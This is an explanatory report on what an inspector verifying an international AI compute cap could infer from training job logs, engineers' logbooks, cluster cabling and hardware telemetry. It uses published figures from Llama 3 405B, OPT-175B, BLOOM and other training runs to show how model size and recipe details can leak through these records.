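# What Job Logs, Cluster Layouts and Hardware Telemetry Reveal About Proprietary AI Techniques

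## What would an inspector see, and what does the operator want to hide?

Companies train large AI models in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of specialised chips wired together to work on one calculation for weeks or months. During training, scheduling software records which job ran on which chips and for how long, engineers note what broke, network switches count the data passing through them, and meters measure the electricity used. If states agreed to limit AI training, an inspector could use these records to check whether a facility keeps to the limit, but the records also describe how the operator built its model.

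The inspector ("verifier" in much of the literature) could be a foreign government or an international body. The operator ("prover") is the company or state whose facility the inspector checks. The usual example of a rule to check is a cap on training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) examines a milder version, in which each country must declare any training run above a set amount of compute and let the other monitor it.

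As of December 2026, no international inspection regime for AI facilities exists. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and open a channel for AI-related incidents, but the terms in Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) include no inspections. In November the two presidents agreed to keep humans in charge of major military decisions that involve AI, but neither side has explained how that will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). A US accord with AI companies provides for independent audits, but it is voluntary and domestic (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

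The tools are not ready either. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computation today, though five years of serious effort would probably change that. In late November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues still described the available mechanisms as unevenly mature and in need of testing (*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*). There are no actual inspections to draw on, so any account of what an inspector would learn has to start from what the records contain.

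### How a training run works

Llama 3 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, is a good worked example. It is well behind the current frontier, but Meta published an unusual amount about how it trained the model, so anyone can check an inference from the records against the true answer. The figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024).

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Llama 3 405B has 405 billion of them. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, one Llama 3 token covers about four characters on average. The parameters are arranged in layers that process the text one after another. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers, and each token passes between them as a list of 16,384 numbers,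 a length called the layer width.

Training repeats a cycle called the training step, about a million times in Llama's case. Each step starts with a batch, a set of text sequences that the chips process together. In the forward pass, the model predicts every next token in the batch. In the backward pass, the chips work back through the layers to compute the gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would alter the prediction error. The optimizer update then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The size of the shift depends on the learning rate, which is a hyperparameter (a setting that the developers choose and the model does not learn).

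Compute comes in units of FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. In the forward pass each parameter costs about two FLOP per token, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass costs about twice as much again. This gives a rule of thumb:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Llama 3 405B trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure the Llama Team reports. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful models of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the inspector would only need to establish that Meta's run stayed below the cap.

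Chips never reach their full speed in training, because they spend part of the time waiting for data and for each other. NVIDIA, which makes the H100 chips that Meta used, rates each at a peak of 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) in the relevant number format. Meta's chips averaged about 400. Utilisation is the ratio between the two, about 40 per cent; the Llama Team gives 41. NVIDIA publishes a formula that ties utilisation to the other quantities:

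utilisation = FLOP per step ÷ (step time × number of chips × peak speed of one chip)

With Llama's figures, the rule of thumb gives about 4.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per step. At 400 TFLOP/s each, 16,384 chips perform 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so a step should last about 6.2 seconds. NVIDIA counts about 9 per cent more arithmetic per sequence, because the rule of thumb omits part of the work of relating tokens to one another, and its count gives 6.8 seconds.

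The formula also works in reverse. Someone who can time the steps, count the chips and make a fair guess at utilisation can calculate the FLOP per step. Dividing that by six gives the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens in a batch. This is a problem for the operator, because an inspector who set out only to add up compute can now work out either of these design choices if they learn the other from another source.

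A model of this size also has to be spread over many chips. At two bytes each, Llama's parameters fill 810 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Developers have four main ways to divide the work:

- Data parallelism gives different parts of the batch to different groups of chips: Meta's 128 groups each processed 16 sequences per step and then combined their gradients.
- Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips: Meta split the model into 16 portions of about eight layers each, and every portion passed its results on to the next.
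- Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside a layer: eight chips in one server each held a slice of every large table of parameters.
- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many alternative sub-networks: with 64 such experts on 64 chips, each token travels only to the few chips whose experts it needs.

Llama 3 405B is a dense model, meaning every token uses all the parameters, so Meta did not need expert parallelism. For a late training stage on very long texts, Meta added context parallelism, which splits each sequence into segments for different chips.

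The way a developer divides a model into pipeline stages can affect how many layers it has. The Llama Team used a 16-stage pipeline, and eight layers per stage would have made 128. The first and last stages carry extra work, so the team removed one layer from each, leaving 126. An observer who knew about the 16 stages would have a short list of likely layer counts.

### The published figures of the example run

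| Quantity | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 billion |
| Layers | 126 |
| Layer width | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | about 15.6 trillion |
| Total compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Chips | 16,384 H100 |
| Tensor / pipeline / data parallelism | 8 / 16 / 128 |
| Sequence length | 8,192 tokens |
| Batch | about 16 million tokens |
| Speed per chip | about 400 TFLOP/s |
| Utilisation | 41% |
| Peak learning rate | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |

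The figures are consistent with one another. Multiplying 8 by 16 by 128 gives 16,384 chips, and 128 groups, each with 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens, make a batch of 16.8 million tokens.

Meta did not use the main configuration throughout the run. It began with batches of 4 million tokens and sequences of 4,096 tokens, doubled both after 252 million tokens, and doubled the batch size again after 2.87 trillion. The learning rate rose for 8,000 steps, then followed a schedule that would lower it to a hundredth of its peak over 1.2 million steps. Meta also lists a configuration with 8,192 chips, which reached 430 TFLOP/s per chip, and one for sequences of 131,072 tokens, which reached 380.

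### The records

An inspector might ask for seven kinds of record. They differ in detail, and they differ in who has a hand on the reading.

| Record | Typical detail | Who controls the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Job log | One entry per job: who submitted it, when it ran, on how many chips, how it ended | The operator, whose scheduler writes it |
| Training logbook | Engineers' free text on failures, restarts and changed settings, sometimes with reasons | The operator's staff |
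| Topology | Plans or files of the links between chips, servers and sites | The operator supplies them; an inspector on site can compare them with the cables |
| Network flows | One entry per transfer: source, destination, start time, size, duration | The operator's switches, or a device that both sides have vetted |
| On-chip counters | Power, temperature, memory use and clock speed of each chip, often every second to every minute | The chip maker's firmware produces them; the operator's software collects them |
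| Power meter | Electricity use of a server, rack or building, from many readings a second to one every quarter of an hour | The operator, the utility, or an inspector with a separate sensor |
| Electromagnetic probe | Emissions close to a chip or cable, up to millions of readings a second or more | Whoever places the probe |

Operators already keep many of these records for their own purposes, so an inspector would mostly be asking for copies. During 54 days of the Llama run, Meta's engineers classified 419 unexpected interruptions by cause, and a diagnostic tool recorded every communication between chips and how long it took.

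An operator can easily delete or falsify a column in a job log before handing it over. A sensor on the power cable is much harder to fool, but nobody can redact part of an electrical signal. So the evidence an inspector has most reason to trust is also the hardest for the operator to censor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both sides vet the monitoring devices and that the data be analysed confidentially. It adds that many of the technologies it discusses do not exist yet or have never faced a serious attempt to defeat them.

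A single record would rarely be enough for an inspector. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method they call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the inspector confirms the entries, and together they show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. Confirming the entries is the intrusive part, because it may mean rerunning parts of a declared job or comparing the register with power and network measurements.

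"No run exceeded the cap" is also a negative claim, and Harack and colleagues point out that negative claims take far more evidence than positive ones. A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but to prove that it lacks one, it may have to account for everything else it was doing. The finite stock of chips makes this easier, because each chip-hour with a confirmed use leaves fewer for a hidden run. But Harack and colleagues also assume that developers can train one model across several data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, an inspector must look at small facilities as well as large ones and work out whether separate jobs belong to the same model.

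### What the operator wants to hide

Baker and colleagues define confidentiality as the protection of sensitive information, above all models, data and code, from unauthorised access and especially theft. That covers things someone could copy. An operator also has secrets that an observer could work out without copying anything, so the full list is longer:

- Size, the number of parameters, which largely determines what a dense model costs to train and to run.
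- Architecture, including the number and width of the layers and the choice between a dense model and a mixture of experts.
- Parallelism strategy. Meta built its own tools to estimate memory use and project performance before it settled on one.
- Hyperparameters such as the learning rate and the batch size.
- Training schedule, meaning the order and length of the stages. Llama's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, grew from about 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six increments.
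- Data, both the texts and their proportions. Llama's final mix was roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent multilingual text.
- Weights, the learned values of the parameters. Whoever copies them has the model.
- Research direction: which ideas the operator is testing, which it has dropped, and what it plans to train next.

The records put some of these at more risk than others. The more immediate risk is that an inspector could infer size, architecture, parallelism and schedule, all of which affect how many chips a job needs, how long its steps last and which chips exchange data. None of the seven is a copy of the weights or the training text. Flow records, for example, give the size and timing of a transfer but not its content. A network tap could intercept that content, which includes parameters and gradients when chips exchange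 data during training.

States also have secrets to protect. Daley expects that a monitor checking a compute threshold would ask about chip inventories, the links between chips, utilisation and network traffic. The monitor could learn from the answers how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do national-security work.

### The transparency-security tradeoff

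Verification requires some transparency, but states will try to limit it when their national security depends on keeping information confidential. Harack and colleagues call this conflict the transparency-security tradeoff. They draw on earlier work on arms control, where the standard example is an inspector who visits a military base to count nuclear weapons and also learns the base's weak points.

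The severity of the conflict depends, in their account, on three things. The first is how sensitive the information is. Saddam Hussein, for example, obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that their findings would expose the security apparatus that protected him. The second is specificity, or how much the inspector learns beyond the point at issue. A method that showed only compliance might involve no tradeoff. The third is what the other side can find out without cooperation. An inspection does no further harm if the other side's intelligence services already know everything it would reveal.

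Harack and colleagues write mainly about states, but they note that companies face a similar tradeoff. They expect that methods good enough to reassure an army or an intelligence service would usually protect commercial secrets too. For job logs and telemetry, an agreement can influence specificity more than any other factor. The sensitivity of a training recipe and the reach of foreign intelligence are largely fixed, but negotiators can choose which records the inspector receives and in how much detail.

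Even simple readings may reveal more than an inspector needs to check the rule. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, suggests fitting chips with tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors. It notes that these devices could not attest to internal information about the computation, but an observer may still infer a good deal from their readings. The Llama Team reports that when all its chips paused together, for instance to wait for a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's state), power use across the data centre could jump by tens of megawatts. A meter that records these jumps therefore also reveals when the pauses happen.

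Designers of inspections have two broad responses. Managed access lets the inspected party shield unrelated secrets under agreed limits. Trusted clusters are jointly secured computers that check sensitive records and release only agreed results. Daley writes that the engineering task is "to separate the compliance signal from the secret". Under his standard, either approach would also have to let the inspected party confirm what the inspector collected, kept and passed on. He considers it conjecture that monitoring of large training clusters can meet that standard against a hostile state.

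## What do job logs and training logbooks reveal about compute budgets and recipes?

An inspector can use the chip counts and running times in a job log to estimate how much compute a training run used and compare it with a cap, but cannot work out the model's size from these figures. What engineers write in job names and training logbooks reveals much more.

### Compute from chip-hours

The estimate multiplies three numbers:

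total FLOP = number of chips × seconds of running time × achieved FLOP per second per chip

Meta published reliability figures for 54 days of the Llama 3 405B run, or 4.67 million seconds. With 16,384 chips at 400 TFLOP/s each, the formula gives 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The whole run used 3.8 × 10²⁵, so these 54 days account for about four-fifths of it. At the same pace the full run would have taken about 67 days.

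The log gives the number of chips and the running time, but an outsider has to guess the utilisation, because a scheduler records how long a job held its chips and not how much of their capacity it used. Meta's own configurations ranged from 38 to 43 per cent. Assuming 30 to 50 per cent gives an estimate of 2.3 to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the 54 days. That is precise enough to show that this compute was below a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would not be precise enough for a run close to the cap.

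A cautious inspector can calculate a maximum instead of guessing. No chip exceeds its peak speed, so at 989 TFLOP/s per chip, the cluster could have performed at most 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the 54 days, or 9.4 × 10²⁵ in 67 days. Both figures are below the cap. They apply only to the number format that Meta used, however, and an H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit formats.

Downtime adds another error. Meta's chips spent more than 90 per cent of the 54 days on useful training, so the correction is small, and taking off a full tenth leaves 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The error was much larger for OPT-175B, an earlier Meta model with 175 billion parameters. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that it was trained on 992 of NVIDIA's older A100 chips at up to 147 TFLOP/s each. According to *OPT 175B*, a reference note on that run, the job was running for only 52 to 59 per cent of the time. Multiplying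 the calendar time by the number of chips and their speed would therefore have overestimated the compute by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. A log that lists every attempt separately removes most of this error, since the gaps between attempts are visible. But after a crash, a job resumes from its last checkpoint and repeats every step it had taken since, and the log does not show how much work was lost this way.

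The inspector also needs to know the type of chip, because without it an estimate of compute could be several times too high or too low. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*, analysed six months of 2025 data from a shared Alibaba cluster with 155,410 chips from several vendors. The largest generative-AI job used more than 2,000 high-end chips at once and over 800,000 chip-hours. At Llama's 400 TFLOP/s, that job would have used about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But one of the most common chips in the cluster is NVIDIA's H20, which has about a seventh of the H100's peak speed, and the paper masks the names of the chips from other vendors.

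### From compute to model size

A total of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP implies that parameters times training tokens equals 5.1 × 10²⁴, using the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, but it doesn't determine either number separately. A small model trained on a lot of text can have the same product as a large model trained on little text, and their job logs would look the same.

To get any further, an observer has to assume a ratio of tokens to parameters. The formula then becomes:

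parameters = √(total FLOP ÷ (6 × tokens per parameter))

| Assumed tokens per parameter | Parameters, from the 54 days | Tokens, from the 54 days | Parameters, from the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 505 billion | 10 trillion | 563 billion |
| 40 | 357 billion | 14 trillion | 398 billion |
| 200 | 160 billion | 32 trillion | 178 billion |

Meta's ratio was 38.5 tokens per parameter, which with the compute of the whole run gives the correct size of 405 billion parameters. The estimated parameter count scales with the square root of compute, so errors in the compute estimate affect it less than proportionally. With a ratio of 40, varying utilisation from 30 to 50 per cent moves the 54-day estimate only between 307 and 397 billion. The ratio is a larger source of error because it can vary by a factor of ten or more.

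A well-informed competitor could still guess the ratio well. Before the main run, Meta fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the best combination of model size and amount of training text for a given amount of compute. For 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the formula gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta chose 405 billion parameters. A competitor who had a similar law, knew the compute and assumed that Meta had followed the law would have estimated the parameter count to within 1 per cent.

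The assumption often fails, though. Zhang and colleagues planned OPT-175B's learning-rate schedule over 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. An observer who applied a ratio of 20 to the same compute would have estimated 51 billion parameters, less than a third of the true size. A company that expects many users may instead train a small model on far more text than the law recommends, because small models cost less to run.

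Two design choices make the inference harder. In a mixture-of-experts model, the formula counts only the parameters that each token uses. A model with 4 trillion parameters that used a tenth of them for each token would need about as much compute per token as Llama 3 405B, and the job log would not distinguish the two. Some developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass. If they do this for the entire model, the chips perform eight FLOP per parameter per token instead of six. An observer who calculated total compute from the chips' measured speed and divided it by six would overestimate the product of parameters and tokens by a third.

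This ambiguity doesn't hinder an inspector who only has to check a compute cap. It gives the operator some protection, as long as both the parameter count and the token count stay hidden.

### The pattern of jobs

A job log covers months of jobs, and the pattern across them shows how a developer works. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), published by Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers six months of 2023 in two clusters of the laboratory's data centre, Acme, with 4,704 A100 chips in total. The laboratory used the clusters to develop language models with 7 billion to more than 123 billion parameters. For each job, the scheduler recorded the submission, start and end times, the final status, the chips, processors and memory that the user requested, and the working directory.

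In one of the clusters, Kalos, pretraining (the main stage of training, on large amounts of text) made up 3.2 per cent of the jobs and 94.0 per cent of the chip time. Evaluation, in which developers test a model on standard tasks, made up 92.9 per cent of the jobs and 0.8 per cent of the chip time. Jobs on 256 chips or more accounted for over 96 per cent of Kalos's chip time. The split was less extreme in the other cluster, Seren, where pretraining made up 0.9 per cent of the jobs and 69.5 per cent of the chip time. An inspector who only wanted to add up compute in Kalos could have ignored nearly every entry, and an operator could reasonably ask why the inspector needed to see the small jobs.

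The small jobs matter to the operator because they show the pace of development. The laboratory tested every checkpoint on about 60 datasets. Users typically submitted these tests together, and each test usually needed fewer than four chips. A burst of small jobs therefore marks a new checkpoint, even in a log without labels. An observer could count the bursts to learn how often the developers saved and tested the model, and whether they started to test it more closely during the run.

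Trial runs also leave a pattern in job logs. To fit its scaling law, Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, on compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. At 400 TFLOP/s per chip, the smallest budget takes roughly 4 chip-hours and the largest 7,000. The log would show groups of jobs, with similar chip-hours within each group and more chip-hours per job from one group to the next. Someone who recognised this pattern could infer that the developer was planning a large run. The log would not contain the models' prediction errors, which the experiments were run to measure.

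Experiments of this kind can make up much of what an inspector has to account for. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, Meta AI wrote in 2022 that research and experimentation can sometimes take ten times as many resources as the final training run. If an agreement covers all large uses of chips rather than just the final run, the operator also has to explain these experiments, which reveal the most about its research plans.

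Large runs also break into separate jobs. Fewer than 5 per cent of jobs in either Acme cluster lasted more than a day, partly because hardware failures interrupted pretraining. An inspector would have to link the jobs by user, chip count and timing to find the total for one model. Engineers at the laboratory did this for two of their own models, using runtime logs that also recorded the training step at which each attempt began and ended. The 104-billion-parameter model lost a lot of progress each time it went back to an old checkpoint. A month later, the engineers saved checkpoints more often for a 123-billion-parameter model and lost much less. An outsider with the same logs could see this improvement. They could also divide an attempt's duration by its number of steps to get the step time, then use that to estimate the FLOP per step.

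How a job ended is also informative. At Acme, mistakes in users' scripts mostly stopped jobs within minutes, while infrastructure failures tended to happen later. Infrastructure caused only 11 per cent of the failures but accounted for over 82 per cent of the chip time of failed jobs. When a large job fails after a day, the likely cause is a broken component. When a user cancels a large job that was running normally and soon submits another of the same size, the engineers may have disliked how training was going or changed a setting.

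The frequency of restarts also hints at the number of chips, so hiding the chip count would not entirely hide the size of a cluster. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* calculates that if one H100 fails every 50,000 hours on average, a cluster of 100,000 will have a failure every 30 minutes. At this rate, 16,384 chips would have one about every three hours, which almost exactly matches Meta's 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. But the method is crude. Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts of OPT-175B in two months and estimate more than 70 automatic ones, or about one restart every 14 hours. Epoch AI's failure rate would imply around 3,600 chips, but the run used 992.

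These patterns remain visible when names are removed. Shanghai AI Lab's *AcmeTrace*, the public version of the Acme log, identifies each user by a code and has no column for the working directory. In one sample entry, a user submitted an eight-chip job just after midnight on 1 March 2023. It failed after 117 seconds. Three minutes later the same user submitted another job of the same size, which ran for 45 minutes and succeeded. Presumably the user had found and fixed a mistake.

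### Numbers and free text

Acme's patterns are easy to interpret partly because *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* sorts the jobs into types, using the division that ran them and metadata such as job names. Without such clues, a reader can infer little about what a job computed from the numbers in a job log.

*OmniPilot* (Balamurugan and Bush, 2026) describes a tool that advises users which chips to choose for running a language model. Balamurugan and Bush hoped to learn from all users' past jobs on the cluster at Harvard's Kempner Institute. They collected 500,000 records from Slurm, a widely used scheduler, but could identify only 903 as jobs resembling vLLM, a common program for serving language models. The records showed how busy the chips were and how each job ended, but not which model was running, its number format, or how many tokens per second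 it produced. Balamurugan and Bush concluded that they could not predict speed across the cluster from this kind of metadata.

This is good evidence that the bare columns of a job log conceal a lot, at least about small jobs, but it is weaker evidence about frontier training. Most jobs on the Harvard cluster used a single chip, and single-chip jobs look much alike, whereas a job on 16,384 chips is almost certainly training a very large model. The true number of vLLM jobs is unknown, so 903 out of 500,000 is not a detection rate. Balamurugan and Bush also chose not to read the job scripts, the most revealing text, because they considered them privacy-sensitive.

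Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did read that kind of text in *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models*, to help schedulers better predict how long jobs would take. They gave a language model the command that launched a job, its launch settings and the path to its source code, and let it open whichever files it needed. In their example, the command includes the words "pile/gpt", which suggest the training data (the Pile, a public collection of text) and the type of model. The language model extracted the rest from the files: 12 layers, a layer width of 768, a batch size of 256, a learning rate of 0.001 and 80,000 training steps. Wang and colleagues note that the clusters of Microsoft, SenseTime and Acme have the full source code and logs of every job. An inspector who used a language model to read them would no longer need a large staff.

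The number of layers and the layer width are enough to settle the question of model size. For a standard dense language model,

parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

OPT-175B has 96 layers with a width of 12,288, which gives 174 billion parameters. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers with a width of 16,384, which gives 406 billion, even though Meta divides the parameters within each layer a little differently from the standard design. Once the observer knows the model's size, they can calculate the number of training tokens from the compute estimate. Llama's full 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives 15.6 trillion tokens, which is the true figure.

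Even a note that engineers write for convenience can reveal a training run's speed, batch size and token budget. *tr11 176B ML*, the run notes for the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM, which the open research collaboration BigScience trained in 2022, includes a one-line command for calculating how many days of training remain. The command multiplies the number of remaining tokens by 105, then divides by 2,048 × 2,048 and by the number of seconds in a day. The result is in days only if each step takes 105 seconds and processes 2,048 × 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million. The command also includes the goal of 341 billion tokens.

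Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* adds that the run used 384 A100 chips. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 TFLOP/s, so at 30 to 50 per cent utilisation they would perform between 3.8 and 6.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 105 seconds. Dividing that by six and by the 4.2 million tokens in each step gives a model of 150 to 250 billion parameters. An outsider who saw only the command and the chip count would have known the exact token goal and had a fair estimate of the model's size. They could also have estimated the length of the run, since 341 billion tokens take 99 days at 105 seconds per step. BigScience needed 109 days to complete its first pass through the data, which contained slightly more tokens than the goal.

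File sizes can reveal a model's parameter count even more precisely. Hugging Face gives the size of BLOOM's saved weights as 329 gigabytes. At two bytes per parameter, that is about 177 billion parameters, if the gigabytes are binary (2³⁰ bytes each), as computers often report them. An error message about a full disk could easily include the file size.

Labels that users add to their jobs can also expose a company's technical choices. At Alibaba, users supply information about the type of job and model, which helped Li and colleagues track the spread of a serving technique called prefill-decode disaggregation, in which some chips process the user's prompt and others write the answer. The average number of chips running it each day rose from 1,041 to 3,841 over the six months. Demand for one non-NVIDIA chip rose sharply from about day 120, after Alibaba released software that made models run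 faster on it. A competitor would learn from these figures which technique and hardware had proved worthwhile, although the data exclude the pretraining of Alibaba's largest models.

Engineers who try to keep names out of such text have to do so consistently. The OPT-175B logbook refers to Meta's outside computing supplier only as "CSP" or "cloud". But *OPT 175B* points out that the logbook for the smaller models in the same family mentions the same tools with "azure" in place of "cloud", which identifies the supplier as Microsoft.

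### Training logbooks

A training logbook records why the engineers did something and whether it worked, which a scheduler does not. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), a list of public logbooks, recommends them as "one of the best sources to learn from" about unstable training and the choice of hyperparameters. The best-known logbooks are from 2021 and 2022, so the details of their recipes are old, but they still show what kind of knowledge logbooks contain.

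Much of a training logbook concerns the loss, the measure of prediction error that training is meant to reduce. Sometimes the loss jumps suddenly (a spike) or keeps rising (a divergence), and the engineers have to rescue the run. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B is 114 pages long, and Zhang and colleagues summarise the main fixes. When the loss diverged, the team lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They learned to choose a checkpoint that met two conditions. The loss scale, a multiplier that keeps very small gradients from being rounded to zero in 16-bit arithmetic, had to be at least 1.0, and the size of the values in the model's final layer had to fall after that point instead of growing without limit.

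The team also lowered its cap on gradient size (gradient clipping) from 1.0 to 0.3 early in training, which made the run more stable. Resetting the loss scale helped after some divergences but not all. When the engineers switched from the AdamW optimizer to the simpler SGD, "optimization plateaued quickly, and we reverted back to AdamW". They had also left parts of the Pile out of the training data, in many cases because tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model suggested that those parts made spikes more likely.

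A competitor with the finished model could learn its size and shape, but would find no trace of the abandoned SGD experiment. Records of failures are useful because a rival who knows that an idea has already failed can avoid repeating it, and a run on 992 chips uses about 24,000 chip-hours a day.

In *Lessons learned*, the BigScience team reports that halving the learning rate from 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ helped in one experiment, but the run then had a huge spike at step 11,500 and took about 2,000 steps to recover. The team put that approach on hold. Waiting sometimes worked, but "more often than not the training won't recover from a spike". One remedy was to go back to the last checkpoint before the trouble began and skip some of the data that followed.

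The main run benefited from these trials. According to *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, the team never managed to stop a model with 104 billion parameters from diverging early in training. It mainly blamed fp16, a 16-bit number format, and training data that contained a lot of garbage. For BLOOM, the team cleaned the data, switched to bf16, which covers a much wider range of values, and added a normalisation step to the layer that turns tokens into lists of numbers. BLOOM's loss then spiked only once and recovered in 200 steps. Someone with only BLOOM's job log would have seen that the run went well, but would have needed the notes to learn what the team had to change first.

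Many entries are more mundane. On 18 May 2022, stas00 (2022), an engineer on the BLOOM run, reported that training had frozen during an evaluation for the second time. The team traced the fault to a bug in PyTorch, the software library it used. Avoiding the bug slowed training by about 5 TFLOP/s. A month later, zh-zheng (2022) wrote in the daily log of CPM-Live, a Chinese language model, that it had trained steadily for a whole day after a restart. The entry suggests that a crash the day before, when a chip ran out of memory, came from the way PyTorch had broken up the free memory. Notes like these save a competitor some debugging, but only until the bug is fixed or widely known.

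By 2026 much of this operational knowledge was public. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) presents lessons from runs on the laboratory's Aurora and Polaris supercomputers, including how to save checkpoints and restart automatically after failures. A well-informed rival would therefore learn almost nothing from a log entry that records only a failed chip and a restart.

Some developers still publish complete logs, though for models much smaller than Llama 3 405B. Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, documented its attempts in 2025 to save the training run of a 32-billion-parameter model. The loss spiked several times without harm, then spiked again and did not return to its earlier level. The team tried skipping the step that had caused the last spike, then tried Muon, a newer optimizer, which "looked great until it didn't". Neither solved the problem,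 and the team decided on more drastic changes. A competitor would read this entry, like those of 2022, to find out which remedies are not worth trying.

honglu2875, in *rig training logs*, goes further and publishes the full records of 342 small training runs, with the loss and the learning rate at every step. Nobody would need to infer the learning-rate schedule from such a log, because they could simply plot it. The file names are informative by themselves. Names such as "lr-batch-sweep-125M" and "moe-lr-sweep-8k" show which settings the author varied and, in some cases, the size of the model. In a company's private directory, a list of similar names would amount to a summary of its research programme.

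A logbook of the Llama 3 405B run would probably have contained fewer interventions to rescue the run than OPT-175B's. Meta saw few loss spikes and never had to correct a divergence, and software handled all but three of the interruptions in the 54 days without significant help from engineers. The entries about changes to the data would have been more valuable. During the run, Meta raised the share of non-English and mathematical text, added more recent web pages, and cut back on sources it had come to consider poor. The 54 days also included 47 planned interruptions, for maintenance or for changes such as updates to the configuration or dataset. A restart to change the training data could look the same in a job log as a restart to update firmware, whereas engineers would have written in a logbook which data they changed and why.

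## What does the layout of a cluster reveal before any job runs?

Before any job runs, an inspector can tell from a cluster's cabling plan how large a training run the cluster could support and which ways of dividing a model would be slow on it. The operator still has many options within those limits, and published designs show that developers with nearly the same hardware choose differently.

### Number of chips

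Meta trained Llama 3 405B on a cluster of eight pods (groups of racks) with 3,072 chips each, or 24,576 in total. At the 400 TFLOP/s per chip that Meta achieved, the whole cluster would need 118 days to reach a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. At the chips' peak speed it would need 48 days, or 24 days in an 8-bit format. An inspector can therefore calculate the earliest date a new cluster could exceed the cap.

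A cluster's chip count is a poor guide to what a particular run used. Meta trained Llama on at most 16,384 of its chips, so assuming that the run filled the cluster would overestimate its compute by half. Estimates based on the switches can be even less accurate. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the network that the Chinese company DeepSeek built for its V3 model. The design could link 16,384 chips, but DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 because of policy and regulatory constraints. A rival can infer from the unused capacity how far the company hoped to expand. The number of chips can also change during a run. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) states that training of A.X K1, a mixture-of-experts language model, went from 1,024 chips to 1,536 to stay on schedule.

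The chip count is also a poor guide to the model's size. The 16,384 chips in the Llama run had 1.3 million gigabytes of memory in total. At two bytes per parameter, that is enough for 655 trillion parameters, about 1,600 times as many as Llama has.

### Chips that share the fastest links

Special links carry data between chips inside a server much faster than the network carries it between servers. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports a difference of about eightfold on Meta's H100 servers. Tensor parallelism needs these links most, because the chips that split a layer exchange results repeatedly while they compute it. Expert parallelism also needs fast links, because tokens travel to their experts and back in every layer that has experts. An observer would expect both to stay within the group of chips that share fast links.

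That group is often a server with eight chips, and Llama's tensor parallelism fits the expectation exactly. NVIDIA's newer NVL72 racks extend the group to 72 chips. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes the GB300 version, in which switches inside the rack connect 18 trays of four chips at up to 1.8 terabytes a second per chip. Spreading experts over 64 chips would be unsurprising in such a rack, but on eight-chip servers the traffic would have to cross the slower network. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports tests on eight-chip servers and, for this reason, warns against comparing them directly with results from NVL72 racks.

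The size of the group limits how efficiently a job runs, but not whether it can run. On NVIDIA's GB200 racks, expert groups can end up spread over several racks if the scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips, does not know which rack each chip is in. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that giving the scheduler this information raised throughput by 20 per cent. The change was in software, so it would not appear in the cabling plan.

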